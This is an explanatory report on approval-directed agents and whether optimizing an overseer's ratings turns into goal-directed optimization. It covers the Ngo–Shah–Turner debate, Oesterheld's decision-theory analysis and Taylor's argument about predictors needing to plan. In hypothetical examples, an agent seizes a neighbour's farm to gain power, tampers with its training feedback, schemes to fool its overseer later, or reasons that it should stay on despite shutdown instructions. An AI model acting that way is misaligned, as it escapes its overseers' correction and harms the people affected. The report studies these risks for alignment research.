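# Whether Approval-Directed Agents Become Consequentialist Optimizers Anyway

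## What is an approval-directed agent?

An approval-directed agent is an artificial agent that takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly on reflection. The overseer is a person, with or without machine assistance, and the ratings apply to individual actions, not to the resulting states of the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend), proposed the design in December 2014. The text is on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI safety, under the title *Approval directed agents*.

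Christiano meant the approval-directed agent as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions to bring about states of the world it prefers. The usual worry about goal-directed agents, as Rohin Shah put it in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), is that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans for its goal, and that even a slightly wrong goal will turn those plans against its users. An agent without such a goal might avoid this risk. Interest in the idea has outlasted the research programme around it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes rejects IDA, the algorithms Christiano hoped to use to build such agents, but thinks the intuition behind the agents may still have some merit.

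### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's example has a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not need to rate anything in practice.

An approval-directed agent is easier to build if the programmer already has a system that answers questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, the program queries the system for the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a harder case, closer to present machine learning, Hugh rates some actions and the system learns from those examples to predict his ratings of the rest. Christiano wrote in 2014 that he felt less comfortable with that version.

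About a year later, in the follow-up essay Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he compressed the rule into one line:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximize } V(a)$$

Here V(a) is the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection. The goal-directed counterpart needs a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and a prediction of which outcomes each action leads to:

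$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximize } \mathbb{E}[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,]$$

Using U requires the programmer to define sensible scores for every future the agent could cause, while using V requires them only for the actions available to the agent. Where the situation matters, M(s,a) denotes the rating the overseer gives to action *a* in situation *s* at the time the agent takes it.

The notation makes the line between actions and outcomes look sharper than it is. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano considers a machine choosing a chess move. He could state a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), what it leads to (keeping the bishop), the result of the game, people respecting his research team afterwards, or living a fulfilling life. These preferences run from narrow to broad, and he says he does not know where in that range the important differences lie.

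### The claimed advantages

Christiano's main claim is that mistakes are easier to correct in an approval-directed agent than in a goal-directed one. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially, the agent behaves listlessly, someone notices, and Hugh fixes it (unless, Christiano adds, Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the mistake). A goal-directed agent with a wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem, since correction would stop it from reaching the goal. In his later essay on act-based agents, Christiano pictures the right interpretation of human wishes as surrounded by a wide crater of good-enough interpretations, and a system that lands anywhere in the crater can improve from there. Even a very crude model of people predicts that they would not approve of an agent killing them and would approve of its asking them what to do.

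Christiano also claims that Hugh, the overseer, needs to know only what the agent knows to score an action well enough to guide it, whereas scoring a whole future, which may span billions of years, would require him to become far wiser than anyone now alive. His example is a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. If he uses at least that much evidence and time, an agent that predicts his judgement does as well as one that predicts the diamond's location directly. This is easy to accept for two boxes but harder for a system whose knowledge Hugh cannot read, and Christiano treats it as an open question whether people with AI assistants could understand everything their AI systems "understand".

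He also argues that the design requires few permanent decisions. The builder of a goal-directed agent may have to decide in advance how it reasons about choice under uncertainty, what it believes before seeing evidence, and how it treats infinite quantities, and the agent may never correct mistakes in these decisions on its own. An approval-directed agent can defer such questions. If a theory of rational choice implies that the agent should do something plainly repugnant, Hugh will give the action a low rating and the agent will not take it. Similarly, an agent with strong instructions to turn itself off may calculate that it would serve its users better by staying on, but it will shut down if they would rate shutting down more highly.

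These arguments are based on the agent's design rather than on trials, and they all depend on Hugh's ratings being sound for the actions that come up.

### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if he thinks it is good and expects Hugh to think so too. So, according to Christiano, Arthur's decisions can be no better than those of whichever of the two is less capable. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. According to *Act based agents*, such agents also have only as much foresight as their users.

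Hugh has several reasons to use Arthur rather than do the work himself. Because the ratings are hypothetical, he can oversee many Arthurs at once, and the hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for far longer than would be practical for the real one, with powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore as well as its final move, and the whole system may then play much better than he does. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer, who then oversees a stronger Arthur, an idea that Christiano later developed into iterated amplification. Christiano thinks the overseer's abilities need only be fairly close to the agent's, and that it would be fine for a person to take days over a decision that the agent makes in seconds.

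Byrnes doubts that this is enough, because an AI system that is inventing new technology will consider plans built on concepts that no human yet understands. Neither a human nor a learned imitation of one can judge whether such a plan is good.

### Where consequences come in

The description so far doesn't specify how Hugh arrives at his ratings. Christiano says Hugh should rate action *a* above action *b* if he expects *a* to have better consequences.

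Christiano adds that Hugh's ratings should account for risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite a 1% risk of disaster. Hugh could prevent this by marking down risky behaviour as such, and approving of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He could also make his ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are. If needless caution does almost no harm and earns, say, 0.995, Arthur stays off the bridge. Christiano says Hugh should probably do both. Under the second approach, Hugh's ratings of actions carry a good deal of information about his utilities over outcomes.

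If Hugh approves of actions because of the results he expects, an agent that predicts his approval must model the results of its actions. A capable agent may find that the best way to do this is to plan internally, working out which steps lead to which results. An agent that plans towards results and acts on its plans begins to look like the optimizer that Christiano set out to replace. He wrote that probably the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI turned out. He suggested letting Hugh's approval govern the agent's inner steps as well.

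### Three things "consequentialist" can mean

The objection is ambiguous partly because "consequentialist" can describe an agent's behaviour, its reasoning or its motivation. An agent can be consequentialist in one of these senses but not another, as an example about booking travel shows. Hugh is speaking at a conference in Lisbon on Tuesday morning, and the agent has to book him a flight.

Suppose first that the agent is a long table of rules fitted to Hugh's past ratings, such as flying the evening before a morning engagement and never accepting a connection of less than an hour. Hugh gets to his conferences, and an observer could predict the agent's bookings by assuming that it aims to get him there on time. Its behaviour tracks outcomes, but nothing in it computes them. Shah gives a similar example of two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses, one by searching for the best move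 and the other by looking it up in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Likewise, if a strike closes Lisbon airport on Monday evening, the table of travel rules still chooses the Monday evening flight.

Instead of using the table, an agent could estimate Hugh's rating of a fifty-minute connection by working out how likely he is to miss it and how that would affect his Tuesday. This is consequentialist *reasoning*, which is computation that compares options by their predicted results, whatever its purpose. Here the agent uses it to estimate Hugh's rating of each booking, then takes the booking with the highest estimated rating.

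Consequentialist *motivation* means choosing actions for the sake of their results in the world, beyond the rating of the present action. It shows where the rating and the result pull apart. Say Hugh is wavering about the trip and would rate a refundable ticket above a non-refundable one. An agent that chooses for the sake of getting Hugh to Lisbon has a reason to buy the non-refundable ticket, because then he is less likely to cancel. An agent that chooses by Hugh's rating buys the refundable one, even if it predicts just as accurately that he may stay at home. (Motivation does not guarantee success, either: an agent bent on getting Hugh to Lisbon with last year's timetable may strand him in Madrid.)

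A commenter on Shah's essay reasonably asked whether "do what Hugh would approve of" is itself a goal. A reply conceded that "not goal-directed" was the wrong label but maintained that the distinction still mattered. In this report's terms, the agent that buys the refundable ticket has an objective, but it is a score for the present action rather than a preferred state of the world.

These agents are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a behavioural definition on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it optimizes some utility function. Their test case is a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. Its goal could be this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to hunger, and many such hypotheses fit the same path. They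 also find conceptual problems with methods that look for goals in a model's internal states, and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Even if that conclusion is too strong, the practical difficulty remains. Years of ordinary bookings would fit "maximizes Hugh's rating of each booking" and "gets Hugh to his conferences" about equally well, and only odd cases like the wavering traveller separate them.

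### Four places where optimization can sit

Christiano defines an optimizer as a box that takes a description of a function and finds an input on which the function scores highly. There are four places to look for something like this around an approval-directed agent.

Optimization can enter an approval-directed agent through the overseer's judgement. Hugh compares itineraries by their likely results, so his rating reflects that comparison even if the agent makes none itself. Optimization can also enter when the agent chooses the available action with the highest V(a). How much depends on the options: picking from every email the agent could send to the airline involves much more optimization than picking from twelve flights. It can also enter through the computation behind a single choice. To predict Hugh's rating of one flight, the agent might run an internal search, generating possible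 delays, trying out rebookings for each and keeping the best.

The last place is the training process, which adjusts the agent over many thousands of bookings until it makes the kind that Hugh rates highly. Training can involve a lot of optimization and still produce only a table of rules. In the comments on Shah's essay, one commenter suggests that creating the noughts-and-crosses table took goal-directed behaviour, and the reply is that the goal used to select the behaviour need not be inside the AI system.

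Much of the argument about training uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. The number is the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives an action (or the odds of each action) for every situation. The *Q-function* gives the total future reward to expect from taking a certain action now. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the definition for an agent that follows policy π after its first action is

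$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number that sets how much later rewards count. Q\*(s,a) is the same quantity on the assumption that the best possible actions follow.

Take a trip with two steps, a flight and then a hotel. Flight A earns a reward of 0.7 and leaves time to reach a good hotel, worth another 0.9. Flight B earns 0.8 but lands after midnight, when only a poor hotel still has rooms, worth 0.3. Without discounting, Q\* is 1.6 for flight A and 1.1 for flight B. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards A, because credit for the hotel flows back to the choice of flight. *Myopic training* reinforces each action only by its own immediate feedback, which amounts to setting γ to zero, so it pushes the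 agent towards B. If Hugh himself foresees the trouble with the hotel and marks flight B down for it, myopic training favours A as well, and the foresight is then Hugh's. (Whether ratings of that kind turn approval into a Q-function under another name is a separate question.)

Myopic training concerns how an agent receives feedback. It does not guarantee that the trained agent will have *myopic cognition*, which is decision-making that gives no weight to anything after the present action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with short-sighted rewards, points out that myopically trained agents can still have policies that work over longer stretches of time. It compares them to language models, which learn by predicting one fragment of text at a time but still produce coherent paragraphs.

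## Is maximizing approval the same as maximizing outcomes?

A critic argued to Christiano that a plan to build a machine that turns everything into paperclips is bad because the machine would kill everyone, regardless of who approved the plan. Christiano agreed that people evaluate a plan mostly by its consequences, and approve of plans whose consequences they like. His proposal leaves that evaluation to Hugh, whose ratings already reflect what he thinks of the consequences.

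Approval may be only an indirect way of specifying a goal. If Hugh gives the highest rating to the action that will bring in the most berries, an agent that follows his ratings chooses the same actions as one that tries to collect as many berries as possible.

Christiano expected some difference because he doubted that scoring states of affairs by how much he liked them would describe even his own behaviour well. People's preferences change over time, conflict with one another and depend on which options are on offer. The critic replied that such behaviour is usually called bias, and that a correct account of good decisions would compare them by the expected value of some utility function. Christiano granted that, under suitable conditions, rational agents would eventually behave in a way that fits a utility function, but he objected to assuming that they already do. The critic's point has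 some force against a design that uses Hugh's ratings *on reflection*, because the longer the hypothetical Hugh reflects, the closer his ratings may come to a ranking of outcomes.

### From reward to approval and back

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that for myopic training to teach an agent anything useful, the feedback on each action must include an estimate of how the action will turn out many steps later. He called this feedback the approval function, M(s,a).

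An agent that learns myopically from an overseer's ratings can choose the same actions as one that learns in the ordinary way from a reward R. This happens when the ratings equal Q\*(s,a), the total future reward expected from each action, because both agents then do best by taking the action with the highest Q\*. If both use Q-learning, a method in which the system keeps a running estimate of the Q-function and acts on it, their estimates converge on the same values.

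Both agents also benefit from the same kind of thinking. If the first agent benefits from planning a route to states with high reward, the second benefits from planning the same route, because that is how it learns which actions have high Q-values. Ngo concluded that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent forms dangerous long-term plans. Both sides seem to accept this half of the argument. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, remarked that if the approval is just the Q-function of the actual reward, the method is the same as normal reinforcement learning. Lindner did not dispute this, and described a spectrum from fully optimizing outcomes to merely imitating a person, with approval somewhere between.

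Ngo also ran the argument in the other direction. The optimal Q-function satisfies an equation that splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Putting M in place of Q\* and solving for R gives

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Nothing here depends on how the overseer arrived at M. Any set of ratings whatever is the optimal Q-function of some reward, and the formula produces that reward. (With γ below 1 and ratings that stay within bounds, the first equation has only one solution, so an agent that learns from R in the ordinary way will end up with M and nothing else.)

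Ngo attached two conditions. First, the formula needs the highest rating available in the next state, which is hard to find when there are infinitely many actions to check, though he expected that one could get very close in practice. Second, the agent must not be able to influence the training process. If it can tamper with the feedback to raise its scores at certain moments, the two kinds of training give very different results. The ordinary agent has an incentive to steer towards those moments, while the myopic agent learns that tampering is good in the states where it happened but should not systematically seek them out. Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, since an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its own training code.

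### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent that picks berries for Hugh is standing at his gate. It can ask Hugh and then go to the meadow, go to the meadow without asking, or seize the neighbour's farm. Counting later rewards, the best action is worth 5 in the meadow (state 1) and 10 on the farm (state 2). None of the three actions at the gate yields berries immediately, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

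An overseer who rates by outcomes alone rates each action at 0.9 times the value of the next state. Both ways of reaching the meadow score 4.5 and seizing the farm scores 9, so the agent seizes the farm. Suppose instead that Hugh objects to going to the meadow unasked and to seizing the farm, and rates both at 0. He still rates picking berries at 5 in the meadow and 10 on the farm, however the agent got there. Ngo's formula then gives the rewards in the last column.

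| Action | Next state | Rating by outcomes alone | Hugh's rating | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then go | Meadow (5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
| Go unasked | Meadow (5) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 |
| Seize | Farm (10) | 9 | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

An agent that learns from the recovered rewards in the ordinary way gives full credit for later steps, so it adds 0.9 times the value of the next state to each reward. The totals are 4.5, 0 and 0, so it chooses to ask. The equivalence therefore holds, and an ordinary reward-maximizer can take exactly the actions Hugh rates highest.

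The recovered reward is not a preference among states of the world, though. "Ask, then go" and "go unasked" start at the same gate and end in the same meadow, yet one earns 0 and the other −4.5. A reward that depends only on states cannot reproduce that difference in Hugh's ratings. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had studied why reward-maximizers tend to seek power, commented more generally under Ngo's post that the conversion does not always work with rewards on states or outcomes alone. A state-based reward could reproduce the ratings if the meadow were split into "meadow, having asked" and "meadow, not having asked", but the state would then include a history of the agent's conduct, and the reward would still express Hugh's original preference about conduct.

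The recovered reward also changes when it seems it should not. Suppose Hugh decides that once the agent has taken the farm, its best action is to hand the farm back, which he rates at 3. He still rates the seizure at 0, but the recovered reward for it moves from −9 to −2.7, because the formula sets each reward to whatever offsets the value of the next state.

Turner gave a more extreme case, in which every rating is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and the agent takes the action with the highest rating. The formula gives a reward that this behaviour maximizes, but nobody would infer that the agent seeks power. An argument about approval-maximizers therefore has to rely on facts about how the overseer computes approval.

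The equivalence shows that feedback on single actions is not safe merely because of its form. If Hugh's ratings match the third column of the table, the agent seizes the farm, no matter how short-sighted its training is. Any protection comes from the differences between the third and fourth columns, and the equivalence does not establish whether real overseers' ratings will differ in those ways.

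### Errors in rewards and errors in ratings

Rohin Shah, who had written an essay on goal-directed behaviour two years earlier, accepted most of Ngo's argument. He agreed that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward and that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition. But he defended approval by arguing that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

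Shah's reason was that most simple rewards favour convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources and not being switched off, which help with almost any goal. Ratings of actions seldom favour these subgoals unless the rater thinks the agent should pursue them. His example was a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles because that scored points. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling.

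The berry picker example shows how this could work. Suppose an error in the specification makes picking berries on the farm worth 100 instead of 10. An agent that learns from the recovered rewards in the ordinary way now values seizing the farm at −9 + 0.9 × 100 = 81 and asking at 4.5, so it seizes the farm. The error in the farm's rewards has changed its choice at the gate. An agent that learns myopically from Hugh's ratings still assigns 4.5, 0 and 0 to its actions at the gate, so it has no reason to go onto the farm, where the error would affect its behaviour.

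This does not contradict the equivalence. If someone applies Ngo's formula after the slip, the reward for seizing the farm becomes 0 − 90 = −90, and the agent again has no incentive to seize it. Shah also said that training on rewards converted from human approval would not create an incentive for catastrophe. The risk depends on which numbers people write down themselves, because that is where their mistakes enter. He saw no reason to make the conversion, however. Someone who has ratings of actions has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and converting the ratings to rewards makes the agent work that out again. Training the agent to predict the ratings directly would be simpler.

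Using approval does not protect against every error. If Hugh carelessly rates seizing the farm at 5 instead of 0, that one mistake is enough to make the agent seize it. And if he bases his ratings at the gate on what he thinks the farm is worth, the mistaken 100 affects those ratings too, and seizing scores 90. Ngo made a similar point in reply to Shah. He thought it meaningless to measure an error by the number of states it affects, because describing the states differently can change that number. The relevant error is in the process that generates the ratings, and a small error there can make many ratings wrong.

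Another participant described a case that neither side's terms handled well. An agent that tries to maximize approval over its lifetime may gain by building something that helps it fool Hugh later, while an agent that cares only about approval of its present action gains nothing by building it unless Hugh approves of that work. But someone could train a new agent, one step at a time, to copy the lifetime-approval agent. That training would be myopic, yet the copy would still take the scheming steps. The participant suggested that "myopic training" should mean training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome, but admitted to having no definition that achieved this.

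### Does the overseer judge by results?

Much therefore depends on where Hugh's ratings come from. In Ngo's example, an agent rewarded for each berry it collects has an incentive to pursue the usual instrumental subgoals. Suppose the reward is replaced by an overseer who approves of actions insofar as he expects them to lead to more berries. If his expectations are right, the agent learns the same subgoals, because the actions that serve them do lead to more berries.

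One possible objection is that such an overseer is far from simple, since he has to predict the distant effects of everything the agent does. Ngo responded that any approval function capable of training a competent agent must contain those predictions. The fact that most approval functions are harmless helps little if none of the harmless ones produces the behaviour people want.

Shah replied that when the overseer sees the agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries, he will disapprove, and the agent will stop. Ngo's standing answer was that a reward can penalize the same behavior, if the person setting the reward can notice it equally well. Shah agreed that this was possible but maintained that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. Neither had evidence for this as a general claim, and Ngo thought it would fail for agents that must devise strategies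 nobody has thought of.

They also disagreed about human psychology. Ngo held that people think in terms of outcomes by default. Shah said this did not match his experience at all. In his view, people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and start predicting consequences only when they face something new. Most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and he doubted that they do so by comparing outcomes.

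The organ case is the human counterpart of Hugh's zeros in the table, because people rate the action low even though it saves more lives. If many human judgements are like that, approval contains constraints that an outcome-based reward would miss. But by Shah's own account the habits don't cover new situations, and a highly capable agent will propose many new things. He conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. But he expected the overseer to be the more intelligent of the two, with help from iterated amplification, and so to have other ways of judging. Ngo agreed that this was their main disagreement. He said he too had mainly been thinking of overseers more intelligent than their agents, and that the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

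Turner's objection applied even to an overseer who does not follow rules. He imagined two agents that are supposed to give him a fun day. One maximizes a reward based on an imperfect measure of whether he has a fun day. He expected this agent to take over the world without giving him much fun. The other takes actions he approves of, and he approves of those he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He accepted that this agent would show a little of the same tendency, because he would not approve of actions that broke the agent. But seizing power takes many steps, so many roughly independent judgements would all have to favour that policy for it to come out best. Turner thought this could happen but was not convinced that it would.

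Ngo denied that the judgements are independent. Turner would judge every action by the same standard, whether it leads to a fun adventure, so a single wrong prediction could change all the judgements.

The chance that an overseer approves an entire dangerous scheme depends heavily on whether his mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the scheme takes ten steps and he has a 30% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that he approves all ten is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. If all ten ratings depend on one belief about where the scheme leads, and he has a 30% chance of getting that belief wrong, the chance is 30%. Real judgements presumably fall somewhere between. The tenth step may look alarming whatever the overseer believes about its purpose, but an overseer who judges strictly by forecast results loses that protection.

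Turner then asked why any of this should produce power-seeking in particular. (Ngo had separately argued that an agent could manipulate its overseer, but Turner pointed out that manipulation doesn't require seeking power.) Ngo answered that to train a competitive agent, the overseer will have to rate actions by how much they help reach valuable states, and power helps reach almost any of them. An overseer could approve only authorized ways of gaining power, but a reward could equally penalize the unauthorized ways. Turner called this the likely crux and said he had no time to reply.

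Shah later drew up the initial goals of the MONA project with Sebastian Farquhar, according to Farquhar and colleagues. The same issue came up in the interview with Lindner, where Filan imagined an AI system that sets up a company structure. Filan thinks through the plan, foresees large profits and approves it, without noticing that the profits depend on something shady that he would reject. Lindner said that in cases like this the outcome reward is "leaking into the approval feedback", and he thought it a matter of degree. In the extreme case, the overseer rates only the results forecast by a perfect simulator or a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen), and approval then creates the same incentives as a reward on outcomes.

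Partial foresight is therefore the most dangerous kind, because an overseer who foresees the company's profit but not the shady dealing behind it may approve of the plan. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profit has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Lindner considered foreseeing only the profit unlikely in a person who thinks a plan through, but he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some participants may know about the shady dealing and bet accordingly.

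He also accepted that the best possible policy under myopic training might still involve a harmful long-term scheme. But he argued that training is unlikely to find it, because training moves a system by small adjustments, and the early steps of such a scheme will usually earn less approval than honest work. Turner had likewise distinguished in 2020 between what the optimal policy for some feedback does and what a given training process will probably produce. Ngo's equivalence is a theorem about optimal policies and does not establish how likely training is to reach them.

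### Two decision theories in one agent

Even if Hugh cares only about outcomes, there is more than one way to calculate which action has the best expected outcome. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examined such an overseer, who scores each action by the expected value of a utility function over states of the world. He mentions that an overseer could instead score actions "deontologically", regardless of their consequences, but sets that case aside. The agent's behavior then depends on two decision theories, the one the overseer uses to calculate the score and the one the agent uses to choose the action that will get the highest score.

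Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. Taking only that box then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. It recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open box always adds $1,000.

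Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made and scores it accordingly. Once she knows the amount, she learns nothing more from the agent's choice, so her decision theory doesn't affect the score. The agent has to predict the amount, and it uses its own decision theory to do so. In the second version, the overseer never sees the money, which is secretly put into something she values. She sees only which boxes the agent took and has to estimate the rest. If she reasons evidentially, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking two at 101,000. If she reasons causally and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, she scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent takes whichever action has the higher score, so its own decision theory makes no difference.

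| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Two boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

The proof for the version with visible money rests on a standard fact about averages. The overseer may know more than the agent, but the agent cannot expect her extra evidence to push the estimate in any particular direction. For an agent and an overseer who both reason evidentially, with U for the overseer's utility, O for what she observes and E for her additional information,

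$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid E, O, a]\;\big|\;a\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The left side is the score the agent expects, and the right side is the agent's own estimate of the utility. Maximizing one maximizes the other, so here maximizing approval is the same as maximizing outcomes.

Maximizing approval and maximizing outcomes lead to different choices in the second row of the table, even though the overseer cares only about results. When the overseer sees only the choice, a causal agent that maximizes approval takes one box because that gets the higher score, although the agent believes that taking both would leave the overseer $1,000 richer. A goal-directed agent with the same beliefs, the same decision theory and the overseer's utility function would take both.

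An overseer who reasons causally has to choose between scoring actions accurately and encouraging the behaviour she thinks is right. After the agent has taken one box, she agrees that the million is probably there, because causal and evidential theorists draw the same conclusions from an action that has already happened. She would therefore estimate the money at $900,000. But if she scores actions by such estimates, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

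Oesterheld thinks the two theories probably recommend the same action in most situations, but he expects exceptions like Newcomb's problem to be more common for AI, since software is easy to copy and an agent dealing with a copy of itself faces a problem of the same kind. He advises designers who want to leave such questions to the overseer to have her assign scores before she makes any new observations of the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. He infers from one of Christiano's comments that Christiano considered this restriction, under which the overseer looks at the action but not its results, essential to the design.

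Shah was less strict, suggesting to Ngo that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of events and then rate each action in it. By Oesterheld's result, this would give the agent back some control over the decision, because the more the overseer learns about the outcomes before rating the actions, the more the agent's own forecasts of those outcomes determine what it does. However, Oesterheld's proofs cover only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he leaves open whether they extend to the long sequences of actions that Ngo and Shah were debating.

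## Does predicting approval require internal planning?

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, whatever Hugh bases them on. If Hugh would spend an afternoon working out where each option leads, Arthur needs a way to reach the same ratings without him, usually in much less time. A table of rules may be enough for routine flight bookings, but not for a question that Hugh could answer only by making a plan.

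Nate Soares raised this problem in a conversation with Jessica Taylor, who published notes on it. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of rational agents for the sake of AI safety. They compared goal-directed systems with systems that act on short-term predictions about people, such as approval-directed agents and imitators. Taylor thought prediction had an important advantage because programmers can test predictions about people against what people actually do, but have no similar test of whether a machine has the right concept of, say, a paperclip. Soares agreed and thought predictions of humans would probably be the best way to specify goals for the first very powerful systems.

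But he argued that a system able to predict a person in a room must be using some consequentialist machinery, because the person reasons about consequences. He worried that people simulated in enough detail might pursue ends of their own, and that designers probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning before they can build the predictor.

### Choosing which thoughts to think

A commenter on the notes questioned this last point, asking why planners should be different when people expect to build predictors for many kinds of system without first understanding each kind. Taylor replied with a fuller version of the argument, but said she was trying to make the best case for it and was not completely convinced.

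A predictor could in principle learn a physical model of a person and simulate it, but this would take far too much computation. Working out what the person is trying to achieve and then planning towards the same thing would take less computation, but would require the predictor to be able to plan.

Taylor's more general point was that a person facing a hard question recognizes roughly what sort of question it is, picks a line of thought, sees what comes of it, and then picks another. For example, someone with a complicated mathematical problem breaks it into parts. A system predicting that person's answer will probably have to do the same, and it will waste effort if it chooses unhelpful parts.

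Suppose the answer takes ten thoughts, and five thoughts look plausible at each step. There are 5^10 possible sequences, or nearly ten million. A predictor that can narrow the choice to two thoughts at each step has 1,024 sequences to try, and one that always picks the right thought has only one. Without good judgement about what to think next, the predictor needs enormous amounts of hardware. Taylor concluded that once a system can choose its thoughts well enough to predict a person, its planning is at least as competent as that person's, though its intermediate steps may look quite different.

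The argument supports consequentialist reasoning but not consequentialist motivation. The predictor compares lines of thought by how much they would improve its prediction. It can do this very well without giving any weight to whether Hugh reaches Lisbon.

The argument also depends on how long the person thinks. Taylor thought it was clear for two weeks of thought but less clear for one minute, which shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict. She expected primitive planning to be enough for many other prediction tasks. For example, a weather forecaster could use a neural network to decide which simulations are worth running, and train the network on how much each simulation improved the forecast. She did not expect anything so simple to predict a person doing new research for more than an hour.

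Christiano suggested defining approval by what Hugh would say after a few hours of reflection. He preferred short periods partly because Hugh's judgment would be easier to predict, and partly because very long reflection might change a person's priorities. An even shorter period would reduce the planning Arthur needs, but make Hugh a worse judge of anything complicated.

### Where Christiano agrees and where he stops

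Christiano restated the argument in the comments and called it "mostly right". He wrote that something loosely consequentialist is an important part of how people solve hard problems, because they have to decide which strategy to use and what to pay attention to. Nobody knows exactly which predictions require this. He mentioned one suggested cutoff, that programmers can directly train a system to do anything a person can do in 100 milliseconds.

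Predicting an intelligent agent is on the hard side of that line. Asking what a person would answer turns any problem that people solve by thinking into a prediction problem, so predicting people is in a sense at least as hard as any of those problems. A proposal that needs only a predictor of people therefore may not have made the problem any simpler. Building the predictor will probably involve building some kind of consequentialism, with the same opportunities for disaster as building any other powerful AI. The danger is greater if the designers don't build it in deliberately, because a search for good predictors will probably produce it anyway, in a form that nobody understands.

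He expected this to happen when researchers trained a fairly simple model to control other computing machinery, such as a memory it can read and write. They would have to train at least part of the system by reinforcement learning. The resulting policies would be consequentialist in the sense that training had optimized their behaviour for a desired result.

Christiano disagreed with Soares and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about what research this calls for. By his account, they reasoned that many theories of rational choice are stable, meaning that an agent using one sees no reason to switch to another. An agent that starts with the wrong theory may therefore keep it forever, so they concluded that researchers need to understand rational choice before they build the agent. Christiano replied that an agent that defers to people is not stuck with its first theory, and he thought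 nobody had given a strong response to this argument.

He considered the response that philosophy keeps producing surprises, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences, and that a mistaken theory might do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it. He saw some merit in this but thought people could make such mistakes about as easily without AI. He also preferred to start with existing reinforcement learning systems, since nobody knew how to align those either. He complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the case where reinforcement learning teaches a system how to think.

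Christiano listed one more reason for studying rational choice, without endorsing it. Methods whose inner reasoning people understand may lose out to more effective methods that they don't understand, and deference to people does nothing to prevent that.

### Predictors that nobody taught to plan

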